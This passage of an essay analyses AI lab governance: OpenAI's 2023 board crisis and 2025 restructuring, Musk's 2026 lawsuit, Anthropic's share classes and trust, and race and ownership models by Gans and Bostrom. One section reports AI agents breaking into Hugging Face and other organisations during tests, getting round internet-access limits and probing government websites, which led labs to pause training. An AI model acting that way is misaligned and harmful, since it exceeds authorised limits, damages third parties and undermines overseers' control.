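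It is less clear that the board was defending the mission against profit. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. According to that summary, the directors removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because they were concerned about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their discretion, but had hurried, had not given Altman a chance to respond and had not expected the removal to destabilise the company.

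Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). If they were right about the deception, safety and trust are hard to separate, because a part-time director learns about a model's dangers mostly from managers. McCauley testified in 2026 that the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she doubted whether the board was overseeing the company in any meaningful way. Brundage and colleagues had wanted outsiders to be able to check a lab's claims, but in 2023 some of the people who legally controlled a lab thought that even they couldn't check them.

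The episode shows that staff and suppliers can overrule a nonprofit board. It doesn't prove that such a board can never control an AGI company, because this one might have won if it had explained itself, warned Microsoft and lined up a successor.

The staff also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened an upcoming sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. At the 2026 trial, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam confirmed that his shares were worth more than $10 million, as The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Sutskever said his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). But he also said he had once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, so his wealth doesn't show that money decided what he did. The signatures on the letter don't show whether employees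 signed to protect their shares, out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought the board had behaved badly.

Belfield argued in 2020 that AI researchers had power over their employers because they were scarce. He was right about the power, but his examples were campaigns against things such as military contracts. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used that power to bring back a chief executive who had been removed by the board responsible for protecting the mission. OpenAI's 2019 safeguards limited how many directors could have a financial stake, but its employees held shares in the returns.

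### What the nonprofit traded in 2025

OpenAI then tried to free its company from the nonprofit's control. In April 2025, former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined nonprofits and lawyers in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the change. Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind a letter making this request, argued that the founders feared what a commercial owner would do with AGI and so had given OpenAI a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. On 5 May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, according to The Elysian.

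Under the final terms of October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation and the cap on investors' returns ended. The nonprofit got 26% of the shares. *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (Wiblin, 2025) describes how the mission legally overrides profit in decisions about safety and security, and how a Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of an unsafe model.

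The nonprofit gave up a claim on any enormous profits in return for a much larger share of ordinary ones. Its share below the caps had reportedly shrunk to 2% as OpenAI sold shares and gave them to staff, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all the caps would have been reached once OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion, after which everything went to the nonprofit. It would then have received these amounts:

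| Total OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's share, old terms | Nonprofit's share, new terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these invented caps, the nonprofit does better under the new terms unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.3 trillion. In 2019 OpenAI had justified its high caps by saying that AGI would be worth vastly more than OpenAI owed investors. If it still believed that, the nonprofit gave up the more valuable part of the profits. The best defence of the change is that OpenAI thought it couldn't raise enough money to build AGI under the caps, in which case the nonprofit's claim on the profits was worth little. The caps had also kept investors from gaining by gambling on returns above them, and OpenAI lost that protection.

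The nonprofit's control changed too. In 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, recorded after the May announcement, Rob Wiblin said that the nonprofit had been able to instruct the company directly and would now be one shareholder among several. His guest, Rose Chan Loui, thought that elements of the old control could survive if the nonprofit concentrated on safe development. One such element is a committee that can stop a release, a power few shareholders have. But its members must learn of a danger in time and resist staff and investors who want to go ahead, which the board had trouble doing in 2023.

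These events give some support to both sides of the argument about legal form. The founders' choice of a charity didn't keep OpenAI a charity, or even preserve the compromise of 2019. But it did give two attorneys general grounds to intervene when OpenAI wanted to drop its profit cap, which an ordinary company could have done without asking them. OpenAI changed its plan after talking to the two officials.

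### A verdict about timing

Musk's lawsuit gave a court the chance to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the for-profit company to be dismantled, according to Michigan Public (2026). On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they took less than two hours and didn't get past the first question on the verdict form.

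The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it that day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the court as dismissing the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely".

So nobody decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had betrayed it. OpenAI's lawyers said the gifts came with no conditions. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that the jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped in the alleged breach, or rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted wrongly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

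Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* described the case as on its way there. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still reported this appeal only as something he had vowed to do. (The appeal that had reached the court by then was in a different case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.)

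A lab's gradual drift from its mission is already hard for donors to police, and the deadline for suing makes it harder. The cut-off dates were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. By August 2021, OpenAI had set up its capped-profit company, taken Microsoft's money and licensed GPT-3, but it still had the cap and hadn't released ChatGPT. A donor who sues that early has to show that a few debatable decisions amount to a betrayal, but one who waits until the pattern is obvious may be too late.

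### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's structure from the inside, and they chose a different one. As well as making Anthropic a public benefit corporation, they gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose a majority of its directors. The Trust's five trustees have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic made public its plans to sell shares on the stock market, on 26 October 2026, it also disclosed how votes would be divided. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes these kinds of shares:

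| Shares | Who holds them | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class A | The public | One vote each |
| Class F | A company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on most matters |
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chooses a majority of the board |
| Class N | Mostly strategic partners | No vote unless the law requires one |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | A vote on a few matters |

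This protects the company from hostile shareholders, and a partner that holds only Class N shares can't outvote anybody. It wouldn't stop a partner from offering the staff other jobs, which was Microsoft's main leverage in 2023. It also leaves the founders with a lot of power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

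If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, their special share becomes worth nothing after a 450-day transition, and the Trust would then have much more power. Until then, the safety of Anthropic's mission depends largely on the founders' commitment to it. Sutskever and Brockman had objected in 2017 to giving one man that kind of control over AGI. Seven founders are harder to corrupt than one, but they also have shares in the same company.

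The 2020 survey of AGI projects could record only what companies said about their goals. Anthropic has since given up some business. According to Financial Express, Anthropic reported in its filing that the US administration had moved to restrict its government work after the company opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also limited its model Mythos Preview at first to selected organisations because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Giving up business is better evidence of a company's goals than a mission statement, although this account comes from Anthropic, in a document meant to attract investors.

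Restraint can also be good for sales. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei told Fortune businesses want models they can easily control and understand. If he is right, much of Anthropic's caution would pay for itself, as Askell and colleagues had hoped. It would then reveal little about what the company would do if caution became expensive.

### Whether competition wore away caution

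Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This is very close to what the Oxford race model predicts, since the leader in that model can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic also made the original pledge when it was much smaller and had less to lose by stopping, so the change fits the argument made about the Windfall Clause that a promise is easier to sign when keeping it would mean giving up little.

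But there are other possible explanations. Anthropic may have decided that a pause by one careful lab would just hand the lead to a careless one, which could be true with or without investors. It may also have found that nobody could clearly define "adequate" safeguards. Without a record of how its directors decided, an outsider can't tell whether the reason was competition, the lack of a clear standard, or money.

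Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents, AI systems that act on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

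OpenAI paused again in September, after more incidents in which its agents got round limits on internet access or probed US government websites. The Associated Press reported that this time the company stopped training its latest models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

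These pauses count against the simplest version of the race to the bottom, in which competition keeps any lab from stopping. OpenAI held back a product even though it had several close rivals and investors with uncapped returns. However, each pause followed something that had already gone wrong, and a company whose software breaks into other companies has ordinary reasons to stop, since it could face lawsuits, official investigations and frightened customers. A reader of the Oxford paper had argued that an AI must be safe in some respects before it is useful, and an agent that ignores its instructions is both unsafe and less useful. Dafoe had also noted that companies can learn to be careful from accidents only if recoverable ones come first, as they did in 2026. The pauses don't show what a lab would do about a danger that hadn't yet caused it any trouble.

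In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz inferred from Anthropic's filing that the company would let in outside evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would slow down only if they did too. He also noted Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own AI research.

Meanwhile, the number of competitors had grown, and Musk added another by starting xAI in 2023. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and an AGI, if one arrives, is more dangerous. This agrees with the Oxford model's usual finding about extra teams, but it too rests on assumptions rather than observations of firms.

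The argument about limited liability has held up fairly well. According to International Business Times, Anthropic warned investors that a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could cause damage too large for the company to insure against. If insurers won't cover the loss and the company can't pay it, the victims will bear most of it.

### Could a charity have won?

After the 2023 crisis, the economist Joshua Gans asked whether OpenAI's original plan could ever have worked. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, Gans (2025) concluded that the plan would fail even in a model where AGI is possible, a safe version is possible and cheap, and some funders will give up profits to see it built.

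Gans explained the reasoning in a blog post, *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?* The socially minded lab wants to minimize the use of harmful or "unrestricted" AGI, but its income must cover its costs. Other firms, which care only about profit, can also develop AGI at considerable expense. Some customers will pay more for the unrestricted product, and others have no preference.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 million people would pay $100 for either version, and another 20 million would pay $100 for the safe version but $300 for the unrestricted one. A charity that sells only the safe version can charge everybody $100 and take in $10 billion. A company with no competitor can sell the safe version to the first group and the unrestricted version to the second, and take in $14 billion. The company can therefore spend $4 billion more than the charity on winning the race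 without losing money.

The charity might still develop AGI first. If a company then entered the market, competition could push the price of the safe version close to zero. The company could charge only about $200 for the unrestricted version, the extra amount the second group would pay for it, and would take in $4 billion. The company would enter if developing AGI cost $3 billion, but at $5 billion it would stay out, and the charity would have kept unrestricted AGI off the market.

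Gans thought entry was the more likely outcome, and that the charity could then do nothing useful. Charging a high price would change nothing, while charging a low one would force the company to cut its own price, and people who wouldn't have paid $300 for unrestricted AGI might pay $200. The charity would do better not to try hard to win. OpenAI had claimed the opposite in its Charter, that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence.

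Gans softened one step of the argument between versions. In the 2023 working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, he wrote that the socially minded lab had "neither the incentive nor ability" to limit unrestricted AGI once it was competing. In the *Management Science* version, he wrote that it could, but only "at a prohibitive financial cost". The result therefore depends more on how much money the funders are willing to lose.

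The result also depends on customers who pay extra for the unrestricted version. The charity would be in a stronger position if Amodei is right that businesses prefer controllable models. If the 20 million people would pay $300 for the safe version and $100 for the unrestricted one, a company that sold both could still take in $14 billion, against the charity's $10 billion. But if the charity entered the market first, a company that followed could no longer count on anyone paying extra for the unrestricted version. Gans measured harm by how many people use unrestricted products, so his model covers misuse much better than an accident inside a lab, which could kill people before anyone had bought anything.

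In his blog post, Gans raised the objection that OpenAI was already winning, and answered that this was hard to tell because nobody had built AGI yet. OpenAI also had investors by then, so any success was poor evidence that a pure charity could have kept up.

The price of computing makes that even more doubtful. In 2017 Sutskever expected the hardware for AGI to cost less than $10 billion in all. Anthropic's named computing contracts add up to roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), while Mowshowitz put its commitments at about $800 billion. The figures aren't directly comparable, because much of Anthropic's computing will serve customers. But OpenAI's donors had given a total of roughly $135 million. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that it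 had needed a commercial structure to pay for computing. On this point the critics of 2019 have the weaker case, though they can still reply that the labs pushed up the price by racing one another.

### Bostrom's case for investors

Gans thought that lasting safety would need a project run by governments, preferably all of them. Nick Bostrom, who had wanted superintelligence developed for the benefit of all humanity, gave companies a larger role. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposed that one or more corporations build AGI under safety rules set by the host government, and that people and governments all over the world be able to buy their shares. He assumed that profit would strongly influence what these companies did.

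He had three reasons. Property rights and company law already exist and may prove sturdier than an institution invented for AGI. Powerful shareholders in many countries would have a reason to oppose a government that tried to seize the company. The plan is also feasible, because it is close to what is already happening. In his *Preamble for LessWrong* he called it "basically the status quo" and said he wasn't proposing it with a very high level of conviction.

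Bostrom compared his plan with an American government project. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so the other 95.8% would own nothing. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything, he put such a project at about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. He estimated that worldwide share ownership was at about 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure his plan would be fairer, though ownership would still be very unequal. The comparison also assumes that people would own an AGI company in the same proportions as they own shares in general.

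Bostrom also thought that rivals who owned part of the winner might race less desperately. The Oxford model gives a rough idea of how much this could help. If a rival cared only about money and owned 20% of the leading company, the highest stake for a single country in Bostrom's example, its enmity would fall from 1 to 0.8. With a gap of 0.2, the chance of disaster would then fall from 80% to 75%. Bostrom expected the effect to be marginal, and thought that China, for instance, would keep its own projects for security reasons.

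His plan doesn't settle whether there should be one AGI company or several. He acknowledged that a leader might need to pause while it tested more safeguards, but couldn't easily do so with competitors close behind. If that is the main danger, he wrote, a government could license a single company and ban or merge the rest. That would end the domestic race, but it would also remove the competitors that might restrain a monopoly.

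One commenter on LessWrong thought that Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* could work on two conditions, the first being that regulators step in. Bostrom largely agrees, since he calls ownership only half of the picture. But he also wants governments to promise not to nationalise AGI companies or tax them punitively, to reassure investors. A government that has made those promises has fewer ways to punish a reckless company, and would find it harder to impose the steep tax on unfriendly AGI that Naudé and Dimitri had suggested.

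The plan protects shareholders better than everybody else. Bostrom argued that an AGI could affect its owners' lives so much that they would care about more than profit. This is plausible for a disaster that would kill them too, but much less so for harm that falls on people who can't afford shares. He hoped that governments, charities and pension funds would buy shares on those people's behalf. According to Kahawatungu, Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth about $48 billion at the valuation of May 2026.

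Anthropic's listing would bring it closer to Bostrom's model in one respect, because members of the public could buy its shares. His example included special founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, so Anthropic's founders keeping 50.1% of the vote is consistent with it. Someone in Lagos or Jakarta who bought a Class A share could make money if Anthropic built AGI, but would have almost no say in whether the company should stop to make the AGI safe.
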